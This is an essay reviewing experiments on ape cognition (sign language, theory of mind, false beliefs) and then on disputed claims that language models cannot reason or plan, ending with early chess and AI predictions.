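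A test without a mirror may suit elephants better. In *Elephants know when their bodies are obstacles to success in a novel transfer task*, Dale and Plotnik (2017) asked elephants to stand on a mat and hand over a stick tied to it. The elephants could do so only by first stepping off the mat, and they stepped off significantly more often than in control trials where their weight didn't matter. This is evidence that elephants understand that their bodies can be in the way, which is a simpler kind of self-awareness than recognising a reflection.

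### From speech to signs

In the late 1940s the psychologists Keith and Catherine Hayes began raising a chimpanzee called Viki at home, much like a human child. Despite years of training, she learned to say only about four words: "mama", "papa", "cup" and "up". But a photograph in Mississippi State University's *Viki Solves Problems* shows her solving a string-pulling problem at eight months.

Viki's failure was weak evidence about whether a chimpanzee could learn words, because chimpanzees are very bad at making speech sounds. In the 1960s Allen and Beatrix Gardner therefore taught signs from American Sign Language to another young chimpanzee, Washoe. She learned more than a hundred and sometimes combined them, as when she signed "water bird" after somebody asked her about a swan.

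The psychologist Herbert Terrace set out to test whether such combinations were sentences. His chimpanzee, Nim, lived from the age of two weeks with people who signed to him. *Can an Ape Create a Sentence?* (Terrace, Petitto and colleagues, 1979) reports that Nim learned 125 signs. In about a year and a half, his teachers recorded more than 19,000 combinations of two or more signs, of over 5,000 types.

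At first the combinations seemed to follow rules. Nim signed "more" before another sign much more often than after it, and usually put "me" or "Nim" after a verb. The researchers checked whether he just preferred to put certain signs first and others last. If he did, multiplying how often one kind of sign came first by how often the other came second would predict how often the pair occurred. Across 124 comparisons, the predicted frequencies had almost no correlation with the actual ones (0.004). Nim also produced too many combinations to have memorised them all.

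But his longer utterances added hardly any information. His most frequent two-sign and three-sign combinations were "play me" and "play me Nim". His longest utterance, at 16 signs, mostly repeated "give", "orange", "me" and "eat". The average length of his utterances stayed between 1.1 and 1.6 signs for 19 months while his vocabulary more than doubled. In both deaf and hearing children, the average length grows.

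Videotapes then revealed the teachers' part in the signing. Terrace and colleagues transcribed three and a half hours of tape and compared Nim's replies with those of children at a similar stage:

| | Nim | Children |
|---|---|---|
| Replies that only repeated some or all of the adult's words or signs | 39% | 18% |
| Replies that repeated some of them and added something new | 7% | 21% |

Nim also signed at the same time as his teacher in 71% of the utterances examined, usually because he started before the teacher had finished. His teachers had not noticed how much he copied them, and neither had visiting experts fluent in sign language. "We weren't paying attention to the teacher", Terrace told Columbia Magazine. People had made the same mistake with the horse Clever Hans.

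Terrace and colleagues then looked at films of other apes. One film of Washoe contained 35 combinations of signs, and every one followed a similar utterance or a prompt from her teacher. In a famous scene, Washoe signs "baby in my drink" about a doll in a cup, but the teacher had just pointed to the doll and then to the cup. When Washoe signed "water bird", she might have been naming first the water and then the bird, and a single example can't settle whether she was.

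Signs revealed an ability that tests of speech had missed, but researchers then read too much into them. In 1979, Terrace and colleagues accepted that apes can learn many separate symbols, but found no good evidence of grammar. In *Why Chimpanzees Can't Learn Language*, Terrace later argued that chimpanzees cannot even learn words, because they use signs only to demand things.

The evidence from Nim was more useful for correcting earlier claims about ape language than for showing that apes lack the capacity. He had 60 temporary teachers as well as his regular ones, and many were not fluent signers. A chimpanzee with a stable group of fluent teachers might have done better. Testing what an ape *understands* also avoids the problem of copied signs. In 1993 Sue Savage-Rumbaugh and colleagues reported giving 660 spoken requests, most of them new, to Kanzi, a bonobo who had grown up around people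 using language. He carried out 72% correctly, compared with 66% for a two-year-old girl. In many trials the speaker was out of sight, to prevent unintended cues. The result is hard to reconcile with the view that no ape can learn a word, but it is weaker evidence that Kanzi had a grammar like ours, because he could often have guessed the right action from the main words.

### Begging from someone who cannot see

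Even with a suitable task, an animal may not care enough to do its best. In a 1962 experiment that Cunningham describes, four gibbons had to remember for 20 seconds where a piece of food was. They chose correctly 80% of the time when it was a raisin, and less than half the time when it was celery. De Waal told Mirsky about two young chimpanzees who had to tell objects apart by touch. They did 10 or 20 trials perfectly and then wanted to play, while monkeys calmly worked through a hundred or more, so the monkeys looked cleverer in the results.

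Motive became a central issue in research on whether chimpanzees know what others want, see or believe. In 1978 David Premack and Guy Woodruff called this ability a "theory of mind". They showed a chimpanzee called Sarah films of a man with a problem, such as being locked in a cage, and then offered her photographs. She usually chose the one that showed the solution, such as a key. They took this as evidence that she understood what the man wanted, but she may only have known that keys go with locks. Philosophers who commented on their paper proposed a harder test, in which the animal has to predict how someone with a false belief will act.

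Povinelli and Timothy Eddy began with the simpler question of whether chimpanzees understand seeing. Their experiments, published in 1996, involved seven young chimpanzees who had learned to beg for food by reaching towards a person. The chimpanzees could beg from either of two people, only one of whom could see them. In some trials, one person wore a blindfold over her eyes and the other wore one over her mouth. In others, one had a bucket over her head and the other held a bucket beside her head.

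The chimpanzees mostly begged from either person at random, though they preferred someone facing them to someone with her back turned. When both people had their backs turned and one looked over her shoulder, the chimpanzees showed no preference for the one looking. Povinelli and Eddy concluded that the chimpanzees probably did not understand seeing as something that happens in another's mind.

The experiments were careful, and one odd piece of equipment could not explain the chimpanzees' failures, because they failed with several. But they lost very little by making a mistake, since a chimpanzee who begged at random would still choose the right person half the time. Wild chimpanzees also seldom need to work out which of two helpful individuals can see them.

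### Competing for food

Kaminski, Call and Tomasello (2008) explain why researchers tried a different test. Almost all the laboratory experiments with negative results had required chimpanzees to communicate cooperatively with humans, while many of the reports from the wild that suggested an understanding of other minds involved competition between chimpanzees.

In *Chimpanzees know what conspecifics do and do not see* (2000), Hare, Call and colleagues let two chimpanzees compete for two pieces of food. A dominant chimpanzee normally takes whatever it can see and reach, and a subordinate who gets in the way risks an attack. In some trials, the subordinate could see both pieces, but a barrier hid one from the dominant. Subordinates often got the hidden piece.

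The subordinates could have done so by watching which way the dominant chimpanzee went and taking the other piece of food. Hare and colleagues ruled this out in some trials by giving the subordinate a small head start, so that it had to choose before the dominant entered. The subordinates still preferred the food that only they could see.

*Do chimpanzees know what conspecifics know?* (Hare, Call and Tomasello, 2001) describes the next experiments, which tested whether chimpanzees also remember what a rival *has seen*. The researchers hid food on the subordinate's side of two barriers. Subordinates were more likely to go for the food if the dominant had not watched it being hidden. They also took more of it when the researchers replaced a dominant who had watched with one who had not, so they were keeping track of which rival had seen what.

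Povinelli's laboratory repeated the first contest, but subordinates did not reliably head for the hidden food first. In 2007 Juliane Bräuer, Josep Call and Michael Tomasello suggested that the two pieces had been too close together, so a subordinate could hope to grab both or had little to gain from choosing. When they placed the food further apart, subordinates again preferred the hidden piece.

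Competition seems to have mattered more than whether the other party was a chimpanzee. Hare and colleagues (2006) had eight chimpanzees compete with a human who could pull food out of reach. From the first trials, the chimpanzees preferred to approach by a route the human could not see, sometimes taking a detour to do so. But these experiments changed the obstacle as well as the motive. They used barriers, which block sight more naturally than the buckets and blindfolds of earlier tests, so it is hard to say exactly how much of the earlier failure was due to motive.

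### Reading minds or reading behaviour

Povinelli argued that a subordinate could succeed in all these contests without any idea of seeing, by following a rule such as "avoid food if a dominant has faced it". This objection is hard to answer because nobody sees a mental state directly. An animal that reads minds must start from what others do and which way they face, and an animal that uses these cues without thinking about minds may behave in the same way. Povinelli preferred the simpler account, in the spirit of Morgan's canon, a rule against crediting animals with more complex thought than their behaviour requires.

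Tomasello and Call (2006), in *Do chimpanzees know what others see*, reply that critics need a new rule to explain almost every experiment, and that there is rarely evidence that the animals had the experiences needed to learn these rules. This is a good reason to take the mind-reading account seriously, but it doesn't settle the matter, because chimpanzees who live in groups have thousands of chances to learn how dominant animals behave around food.

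The psychologist Cecilia Heyes proposed a test that depends on the animal's own experience. A chimpanzee tries on two pairs of goggles that look different, only one of which lets the wearer see. It has never watched anyone else wear either pair. If it then treats a person in the opaque goggles as blind, it cannot be relying on a rule about how people in those goggles behave.

Karg and colleagues (2015) used this idea. Chimpanzees first learned at close range that they could see through one object but not another. Both objects looked opaque from where the chimpanzees would later sit. The chimpanzees then followed a human's gaze in the same way whichever object the human looked at. When competing for food, however, they took account of what the human could see. The ability appeared in one test and not the other, much as Tomasello and Call would have expected. A sceptic can still say that the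 chimpanzees learned where they themselves could see through the material and extended this to others without any idea of an inner experience. But extending it to others is already close to what most people mean by knowing what somebody sees.

### Where apes look

False beliefs proved much harder. *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature to the Shared Intentionality Theory* describes the classic test for children. A doll called Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves. Anne then moves the marble to a box. The child has to say where Sally will look for it, and the correct answer is the basket.

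Apes failed the versions of the false-belief test adapted for them. Kaminski and colleagues found that chimpanzees took account of whether a competitor had seen where food was, but not of whether the competitor was mistaken about it. Six-year-old children managed both. Bugnyar (2017) writes in *Apes perform like infants in false-belief tasks* that researchers had considered understanding false beliefs to be beyond other animals.

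In 2016 Christopher Krupenye, Fumihiro Kano and colleagues tried a test that required almost no effort from the apes, who sipped juice while an eye tracker recorded where they looked on a screen. In one film, a man watched a person in an ape suit hide in one of two haystacks. After the man left, the "ape" moved to the other haystack and then ran away. The man came back with a stick to hit the "ape". If the viewers expected him to act on his false belief, they should look at the haystack where he had last seen the "ape" hide. In a second film, the man was looking for a stone in one of two boxes. The stone was gone by the time he returned, so the viewers had no reason to look at its real location.

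About 40 chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans watched the first film. Thirty of them looked at a haystack as the man approached, and 20 of these looked at the correct one first. For the second film, 17 out of 22 looked at the correct place first. This was respectable evidence, but not overwhelming. If the apes were looking at random, a result at least as lopsided as the first would come up about one time in ten, and one at least as lopsided as the second about one time in sixty.

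Critics raised two main objections. The apes may have known only a behavioural rule, that people search for things where they last saw them. Heyes also argued that colours and movements in the films might have steered the apes' attention and memory, without the apes thinking about the man at all. Krupenye and colleagues tested her suggestion in 2017 by replacing the actors with moving shapes. The apes no longer tended to look at the correct place, but they also made far fewer anticipatory looks of any kind, which makes this null result less informative.

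Kano and colleagues dealt with the first objection in a 2019 experiment. *When shapes are more than shapes* summarises the earlier films, in which an ape-like figure moves an object between two boxes without a human-like actor's knowledge. The 2019 film was similar, but the actor was behind a barrier during the move. Some apes had learned from their own experience that the barrier was opaque, and others that it was see-through. Only those that had learned it was opaque looked at the box that an actor unaware of the move would search. Both groups watched the same film, so its colours, its movements and the actor's behaviour cannot explain the difference.

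### How the gaze test fared with children

Krupenye and colleagues borrowed their method from research on infants. In 2007 Victoria Southgate and colleagues reported that 17 of 20 two-year-olds looked first at the place where a person with a false belief would search. Children don't usually pass the spoken version until about age four, so the gaze test seemed to reveal a capacity that the spoken test had missed because of its language demands.

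Other laboratories then had trouble getting the same result. In 2018 Louisa Kulke and Hannes Rakoczy collected many failed or partial replications of this and similar tests, with children and adults. Dora Kampis, Southgate and colleagues reported in 2021 that they had tried to repeat the 2007 experiment closely in two laboratories and failed.

If healthy adults, who certainly understand false beliefs, do not reliably look at the correct place, the test has low sensitivity, and an ape that fails it may still understand. But unstable results in humans also make it more likely that some of the original positive findings were flukes. The ape findings are somewhat less likely to be flukes because the effect appeared with two films and again with the barrier, but largely the same group of researchers ran all three experiments. An independent replication with apes would be more useful than further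 argument about the existing experiments.

Researchers have also looked for evidence in apes' actions. *Great apes distinguish true from false beliefs in an interactive helping task* (2017) used a test designed for toddlers. A person puts an object in one box, somebody moves it to another, and the person then struggles to open the first box. If she saw the move, she presumably wants that box open. If she missed it, she probably wants the object, so the helpful response is to open the other box. As a group, apes responded differently in the two situations. But an ape could do so by noticing that the person had been absent, without understanding that she now believed something false.

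In 2025 Luke Townrow and Krupenye tested three bonobos, including Kanzi, who had to point out a hidden treat before a human partner could give it to them. Sometimes the partner had watched someone hide it, and sometimes a screen had blocked the view. The bonobos pointed sooner and more often when the partner had not seen. Povinelli and Eddy's chimpanzees had failed in this kind of cooperative task with a human. The bonobos had far more experience of communicating with people than those chimpanzees, so their success does not mean that the chimpanzees had the same ability. The study also tested whether bonobos respond to a partner's ignorance, not a false belief. The best evidence that apes can track false beliefs still comes from where they look.

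## Language models said to be unable to reason or plan

When a language model fails at a problem, researchers can retest it with a different prompt or try a newer model a few months later. Both kinds of retest have overturned denials. If the same model succeeds with a different prompt, the denial was wrong when the experts made it. If only a newer model succeeds, the experts may have been right about the model they tested and wrong only about language models in general.

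### A bear and a sum

In July 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in *Climbing towards NLU* that a system trained only on the form of language has "a priori no way to learn meaning". They used "form" for the text itself and "meaning" for the link between the text and what a speaker wants to convey. In their thought experiment, a very clever octopus taps an undersea cable between two islands, learns the patterns in the messages and starts replying in place of one islander. Its small talk is convincing, but when the other islander is attacked by a bear and asks what to do with some sticks, the octopus has no useful answer because it has never connected the words with bears or sticks.

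Bender and Koller gave a similar plea for help to GPT-2, which OpenAI had released in 2019, and its replies were useless. It also failed when they asked it to complete "Three plus five equals". They wrote that this problem was beyond GPT-2 and, they would argue, any pure language model.

By the time the paper appeared, OpenAI had announced GPT-3, which had also learned only from text but was more than a hundred times larger. Given some worked examples in the prompt, it got essentially all two-digit additions right and about 80% of three-digit ones. People who gave it the plea about the bear got some usable advice among the odd replies.

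The prediction about arithmetic therefore failed almost at once with a newer model, though the verdict on GPT-2 still holds. The argument about meaning is harder to test, because Bender and Koller could accept every correct sum and still deny that GPT-3 understood numbers. But they had chosen the bear and the sum as cases where a model's failure to learn meaning would show in its answers, and GPT-3's answers often showed no such failure.

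### A glass of juice

The psychologist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis tested GPT-3 and, in *MIT Technology Review* in August 2020, called it "not a reliable interpreter of the world". OpenAI had not given them access, so a colleague, Douglas Summers-Stay, ran their problems for them. In the best-known problem, you absent-mindedly pour a teaspoon of grape juice into your cranberry juice. You have a cold and can't smell it, and you are very thirsty. GPT-3 continued the story by having you drink it and die.

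GPT-3 was wrong about the juice, but it had been trained to continue text, and a story that dwells on a strange mixture and a lost sense of smell could well be about a poisoning. Others, including Gwern Branwen, a writer who spent much of that summer testing GPT-3, reran similar problems with different prompts and got sensible answers to several. Branwen concluded that sampling a model's output can prove the presence of knowledge but not its absence.

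These retests, too, were weak evidence when only two or three answers were plausible, because the tester knew the right one and could keep rewording the question until the model gave it. Marcus and Davis had also called GPT-3 *unreliable*, and a model that succeeds only on the fifth wording is unreliable. Better tests of GPT-3 overturned the claim that it could not solve particular problems, but not the claim that it was unreliable.

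In 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander found that a newer version of GPT-3 got several of the published problems right. Marcus and Davis replied that the model might have been trained on them.

### "Let's think step by step"

Takeshi Kojima and colleagues ran a much better controlled retest in 2022. A version of GPT-3 correctly answered 17.7% of the 600 arithmetic word problems in a set called MultiArith. When they added "Let's think step by step" after each question, let the model write out its reasoning, and asked for the final answer in a second prompt, it answered 78.7% correctly. On GSM8K, a harder set of school problems, its score rose from 10.4% to 40.7%.

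The extra sentence contains no information about the problems. It probably helps because the model produces its answer one fragment at a time and can draw on intermediate results it has already written when it produces the next step.

Kojima and colleagues tried several phrases on MultiArith and reported the best, which can exaggerate an effect. But other requests for step-by-step work also produced scores above 70%, while "Abrakadabra!" produced a score of about 15%. Anyone who had concluded from the 17.7% score that this model could not do such problems would have been wrong. The best phrase did not improve results on common-sense questions, though.

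Developers later trained models to write long chains of thought without being asked. These are now known as reasoning models.

### Planning with blocks

In computer science, planning means finding a sequence of actions that leads from a starting situation to a goal. In Blocksworld, the standard exercise, a planner restacks lettered blocks one at a time and may lift a block only if nothing is on top of it. In 2022, Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues at Arizona State University wrote in a paper's title that large language models "still can't plan". Their test set, PlanBench, became the usual evidence for this claim.

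In 2023, GPT-4 solved about a third of PlanBench's Blocksworld problems but almost none in a version called Mystery Blocksworld. *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans* (2026) explains that this version keeps the rules but changes the names, so "pick up", for example, becomes "attack". New names make no difference to a program that works from the rules, so the researchers inferred that GPT-4 relied on familiar words. In 2024, Kambhampati and colleagues generalized the claim, writing that language models that produce text one fragment after another "cannot, by themselves, do planning or self-verification".

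Later that year the same group tested o1-preview, one of OpenAI's first reasoning models. It solved 97.8% of the ordinary problems and 52.8% of the renamed ones, but only about 24% of longer problems with up to 20 blocks.

*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) then used a much harder test. Its block problems have up to 477 blocks and can need more than 1,000 steps, compared with at most five blocks and 16 steps in PlanBench. The researchers generated 45 new tasks in each of eight domains, such as transporting goods and pushing crates, and made a second version of every task with the names replaced by random strings. The models had no tools, and a program checked every plan. For comparison, the researchers also ran conventional planning programs, including Scorpion Maidu, which had won a track of the 2023 International Planning Competition.

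| | Solved with ordinary names (of 360) | Solved with random names (of 360) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (conventional planner) | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

All the language models worked under the same conditions, so the difference in their results comes from the models, not the test. The results suggest that the sceptics were broadly right about the models they had tested. GPT-4.1, like GPT-4 before it, could not do the task once the names were gone. However, the results contradict the sceptics' general claim about language models. Its defenders can say that they meant only standard language models, not reasoning models, which have had extra training. But reasoning models also produce text one fragment at a time, and the ones tested had no outside planner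 to help them.

Gemini's lead over the conventional planner is small and uneven. It solved 44 sandwich-making tasks to the planner's 23, but 16 planetary rover tasks to the planner's 31. It also needed far more computing power than the planners, which ran on a single processor core.

Better testing conditions also raise the scores of some newer models. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that GPT-5-mini averaged 76.6% on four PlanBench sets on its own and 91.6% with a planning scaffold. Gemini 3 Flash averaged about 97% either way, so PlanBench scores no longer distinguish the best models.

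A model can also fail a test because it isn't allowed to write enough. In *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026), the open model QwQ-32B typically wrote 15,000 to 20,000 tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) before it solved a renamed block problem, so a tester who stopped it after a page would have recorded a failure.

### The Illusion of Thinking

In June 2025, a team at Apple published the best-known denial about reasoning models, *The Illusion of Thinking*. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues reported that these models face "a complete accuracy collapse beyond certain complexities", and thought that current approaches might be meeting "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning". Newspapers around the world reported on the paper.

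The team used puzzles because their size is easy to change. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. Moving $n$ disks takes at least $2^n - 1$ moves. In River Crossing, several actors and their agents must cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another agent unless their own agent is there too. The team also used a puzzle with jumping checkers and a version of Blocksworld.

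The researchers tested each model 25 times on each puzzle size. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with its reasoning switched on, solved the Tower of Hanoi almost every time with five disks and hardly ever with eight or more. As the puzzles neared the size at which the models failed, the models began to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of space left. They failed at about the same sizes even when the prompt included the solution method.

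The quickest reply came from Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment written largely by the model Claude Opus. It made three main points:

- River Crossing has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three. The Apple team had tested such cases and counted them as failures.
- The full list of moves for a large Tower of Hanoi does not fit into a model's maximum output. At ten tokens per move, 13 disks need about 82,000 tokens, and the limit was 64,000.
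- When Lawsen asked for a short program that prints the moves for 15 disks, several models wrote a correct one.

The first point is right. In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues dropped River Crossing with six or more pairs and the Tower of Hanoi with more than 12 disks. But they pointed out that the models had already failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves.

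The second point, about the token limit, explains less. The collapse came at about eight disks, where the solution takes 255 moves and only about 2,500 tokens. Models also usually made their first wrong move long before they reached the limit, at around move 40 with eight disks. Lawsen accepts that the collapse comes well before the limit and suggests that models choose to stop early, which may explain some short answers but not illegal moves.

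The program for the Tower of Hanoi is in many textbooks, so a model could write it from memory. Lawsen also ran only a few trials.

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) repeated both disputed puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the Tower of Hanoi, they asked for only a few moves at a time so that output length could not be the problem, but the model still began to fail at around eight disks. In River Crossing, they used only solvable cases, and the model succeeded with as many as 100 pairs.

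The River Crossing result sounds more impressive than it is. With 100 pairs, the boat held four people, so the puzzle could be solved in 197 crossings by repeating a simple pattern in which two pairs cross and one pair brings the boat back. The model did worst with only four or five pairs and a boat for three, where it had to search for a solution.

### A sudden collapse from small errors

Researchers also disagree about what a collapse in accuracy means. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues tested newer models, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Pro, on nine puzzles in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026). Accuracy was high on easy versions but fell sharply, often by more than 50%, as the puzzles grew. They had assumed that genuine reasoning would get worse gradually, so they took the sudden fall as a sign that the models relied on brittle shortcuts.

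But their own formula undermines this. If a model gets each move right with probability $p$, independently of the others, its chance of solving a Tower of Hanoi with $n$ disks is at best

$$P(\text{solved}) = p^{\,2^n - 1}$$

With $p = 0.99$, the chance is 73% for five disks, 28% for seven, 8% for eight and about 1 in 29,000 for ten. The success rate collapses within a few disks, even though the model's accuracy on each move stays the same.

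*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) provides some evidence for this explanation. The experiment used randomly labelled disks, to rule out memorised solutions, and tested models on the first moves of a ten-disk puzzle. Accuracy fell sharply as the number of moves grew, and the decline fitted an accumulation of small random errors.

However, a constant error rate can't fully explain the failures. A model that almost always gets through the 31 moves for five disks should not usually make a mistake by move 40 with eight disks. A constant rate also doesn't explain why the Apple team's models could make 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but failed at an 11-move River Crossing. The Apple team suspects that large River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, so the models had less to learn from.

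If small errors are the main problem, checking each step should help. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that decides each move by a vote among several answers from a model. Each move is handled in a new call that includes the rule for choosing moves. The system completed more than a million moves without an error, enough to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks. It did not have to discover the method, but the models the Apple team tested had failed even when they were given it.

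Shojaee and colleagues do not accept that a model's success with tools answers their claim. They argue that a mathematics teacher who sets an integral wants to know whether the student understands integration, not whether software can solve it. That is reasonable for judging what a model can work out unaided, but if the question is what somebody could get done with the model, scaffolds and programs also count, since people can supply them.

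Part of the River Crossing result came from a faulty test. Other researchers reproduced the Tower of Hanoi result in models without tools, but it is better evidence of unreliable execution over many steps than of a barrier to reasoning.

### Did the models learn the test?

The sceptics' best reply is Marcus and Davis's suspicion that a model's later success may be only memory. Once researchers publish a failure, the problem and its answer can end up in the next model's training data. The Apple team found a hint of something similar in a mathematics competition for American schools. People did better in 2025 than in 2024, but models did worse, perhaps because the 2024 problems were already in their training data.

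Memorisation can't explain why the same model succeeds when only the prompt changes. Kojima and colleagues used one model with two prompts, so anything it had memorised was available to it both times. The objection does apply to newer models, and the remedy is to test them on unpublished problems. OpenAI searched GPT-3's training data for the three-digit additions in its test and found only 17 of the 2,000. Corrêa and colleagues used only newly generated planning tasks.

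A model can't have memorised the answers to new problems, but it may have trained on problems of the same type. Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning text shows that it often recognised Blocksworld and three other domains from their structure, even with random names. But in the four domains it never recognised, it solved 134 tasks with random names and 141 with ordinary ones, so recognition can't account for most of its success.

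Practice is also not cheating in itself. A child who has practised long division and can now divide new numbers has learned to divide. But if a model has practised one type of problem, its success on that type is weaker evidence that it can reason in general.

### What models still fail to do

The clearest surviving denial concerns long, exact calculation without tools. Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026), in *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, designed a puzzle that a model cannot have seen before, because a computer generates each one at random. It works like this:

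1. A hidden rule consists of a long list of terms. Each term has its own on/off switch and three of 12 inputs, and it counts only if the switch is on and all three inputs are 1.
2. The rule's output is 1 if an odd number of terms count, and 0 otherwise.
3. The model sees the first terms on the list and 32 examples of inputs with their outputs. It has to find the three inputs in the next term.

To do so, it must work out what the known terms contribute to each example, cancel that, and find which three inputs explain the rest. There are 220 possible answers, so a guess is right about 0.5% of the time.

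Without tools, Sol 5.6 found the next term in 10 of 10 puzzles with 15 known terms, and Opus 4.8 in 6 of 10. With 127 known terms, which means checking about 2,000 active terms across the 32 examples, each model solved 3 of 100. With 255, Sol solved 1 of 100 and Opus none. When the models could write and run code, Sol solved 50 of 50 puzzles with 127 known terms and Opus 49 of 50, and both solved at least 88% with 255.

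A further experiment with two smaller models shows that success depended on running the code. The researchers let the models solve one step with code, then took away the ability to run it. The models could still see their working program and had several attempts at the next step, but they were right at most 0.4% of the time.

These models therefore could not do this calculation unaided, but they could solve the problem. Stronger models have since come out, so the limit may have moved.

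A second denial is that a language model cannot guarantee that its plan works, let alone that it is the shortest possible. This is true, which is why Corrêa and colleagues checked every plan with a separate program. They judge that conventional planners, which can prove that a plan is the shortest, still have a decisive advantage when the task is to find the shortest plan.

Neither limit supports the old claim that language models cannot reason at all. Koplow and colleagues themselves write that reported solutions to open problems suggest reasoning models can reason to some extent beyond their training data. They cite OpenAI's claim in September 2026 to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids.

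### Old models and claims about "AI"

Papers can repeat a denial after newer models have overturned it. *Search, Fail, Recover*, a paper from July 2026, states that standard models "fail reliably on instances beyond a few blocks" and cites work from 2023 and 2024. That may be true of the models in those studies, but a reader in 2026 could easily assume it describes current ones.

*Frontier Lag*, an audit by David Gringras and Misha Salahshoor, measured how common such mismatches are. They searched a large database for papers published between January 2022 and April 2026 and used a language model to pick out 18,574 that tested language models on practical tasks, many of them medical. They compared the strongest model in each paper with the best one available at the time of the test, using the Epoch AI Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

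The median paper tested a model that was 10.45 points behind, about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, which came out nine months apart. The gap grew by about four points a year. In 2025, roughly one paper in eleven still tested no model better than GPT-3.5, which dates from 2022.

The direction of this result is solid, but its size depends on the assumed delay between testing and publication. Most papers don't give the date of their tests, so Gringras and Salahshoor assumed the tests took place 180 days before publication. The gap was 14.84 points if they assumed no delay and 3.83 if they assumed a year. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and had a model with a score, the median gap was 3.52.

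The abstracts rarely reflect these details. An estimated 52.5% draw conclusions about "AI" or language models in general rather than the model tested, and the odds of this rise by about 23% a year. Of the abstracts about models that can reason step by step, only 2.2% state whether the reasoning was switched on, which is a serious omission given Kojima's result. Even among the full texts that the audit could check, the share was 21.2%.

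Gringras and Salahshoor point out that a finding can be true even if the model tested is old. They did not rerun any of the experiments, but some of the failures would presumably recur with the best current model.

They also tested whether papers with negative conclusions used more outdated models than papers with positive ones, as one might expect if sceptics relied on old evidence, but found no support for this. The gap for negative papers was 0.29 points smaller, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.79 smaller to 0.20 larger.

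Even when the lag is equal, it weakens negative findings more than positive ones. The best models of 2026 can probably do what GPT-4 could do in 2023, so findings of what GPT-4 could do are still a fair guide to their abilities, but findings of what it could not do are a much weaker one.

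## Predictions about chess, Go and mathematics

Experts who say that computers will never do something, or won't for decades, usually argue from a theory or from the pace of past progress. Chess, Go and mathematics are useful for checking such predictions because a checkmate or a correct answer is hard to dispute. Experts in these fields have also made predictions that were far too optimistic.

### Herbert Simon's ten years

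In November 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new theorem. He also expected computers to write music that critics valued, and most theories in psychology to take the form of computer programs.

A computer first beat the reigning chess champion in a match in 1997, thirty years after Simon's deadline. When his prediction about a theorem came true depends on what counts as important. In 1996 a theorem-proving program settled a question in algebra that mathematicians had been unable to answer since the 1930s. By July 2026, according to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, AI systems had made significant contributions to research mathematics on their own, for example on the unit distance problem, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly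 one unit apart. Simon was no more cautious in 1965, when he wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965) that such forecasts followed a pattern in which researchers had an early success on easy problems, predicted rapid progress and then got stuck. For example, Herbert Gelernter had written a program that proved theorems in school geometry. In 1960 he claimed that hardly any expert would deny that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory three years later, but in 1963 no machine was doing so.

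Other people exaggerated what the programs had already done. The cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby praised Gelernter's program for proving that an isosceles triangle has two equal angles, using a proof that "the greatest mathematicians of 2000 years have failed to notice". Pappus knew this proof in about 300 AD. Simon and his colleagues described their unfinished chess program as good in the opening, and a philosopher soon wrote that machines could play "a good game". In October 1960 a ten-year-old novice beat the chess program in 35 moves.

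### What Dreyfus said about chess

Dreyfus argued that programs did well at simple games because they could "count out" the possible moves and replies. Chess has too many for this. A player has about 30 legal moves, so looking $n$ moves ahead means considering about $30^n$ sequences, or 729 million for six moves. A computer a thousand times faster could look only about two moves further, because $30^2$ is 900.

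According to Dreyfus, strong human players first notice that a rook is undefended or that one side of the board looks weak, and only then work through the moves there. He thought noticing such things depended on a vague awareness of the whole board, which programmers could not turn into rules. Even "danger" is hard to define for a program, because whether a piece is in danger depends on the rest of the position.

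In his report, he wrote that "no chess program can play even amateur chess", describing the programs of 1965. He accepted that a computer could in principle calculate the whole game, but he listed chess and Go as "uncomputable games", meaning that nobody could do it in practice. He thought significant progress on such problems would have to wait for an entirely different sort of computer, and that for digital computers "the boundary is near".

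People later made Dreyfus's claims sound cruder than they were. Martin and Williams (2025), in *What ChatGPT still can't do (but we might do with it)*, traced a story in *Newsweek* that he had said no computer would ever beat a ten-year-old. He had only reported the 1960 game. Dreyfus also made his own record sound better than it was when he said on television, the day after the 1997 match, that he had always held that computers could in principle play world-champion chess. That was true, but it left out his pessimism about what they could do in practice.

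### From Mac Hack to Deep Blue

In 1967 Dreyfus, a self-described "rank amateur", lost to Mac Hack, a chess program that Richard Greenblatt had written at MIT. A newsletter for AI researchers printed the game along with Dreyfus's sentence about amateur chess. He protested that the sentence was a statement of fact, not a prediction.

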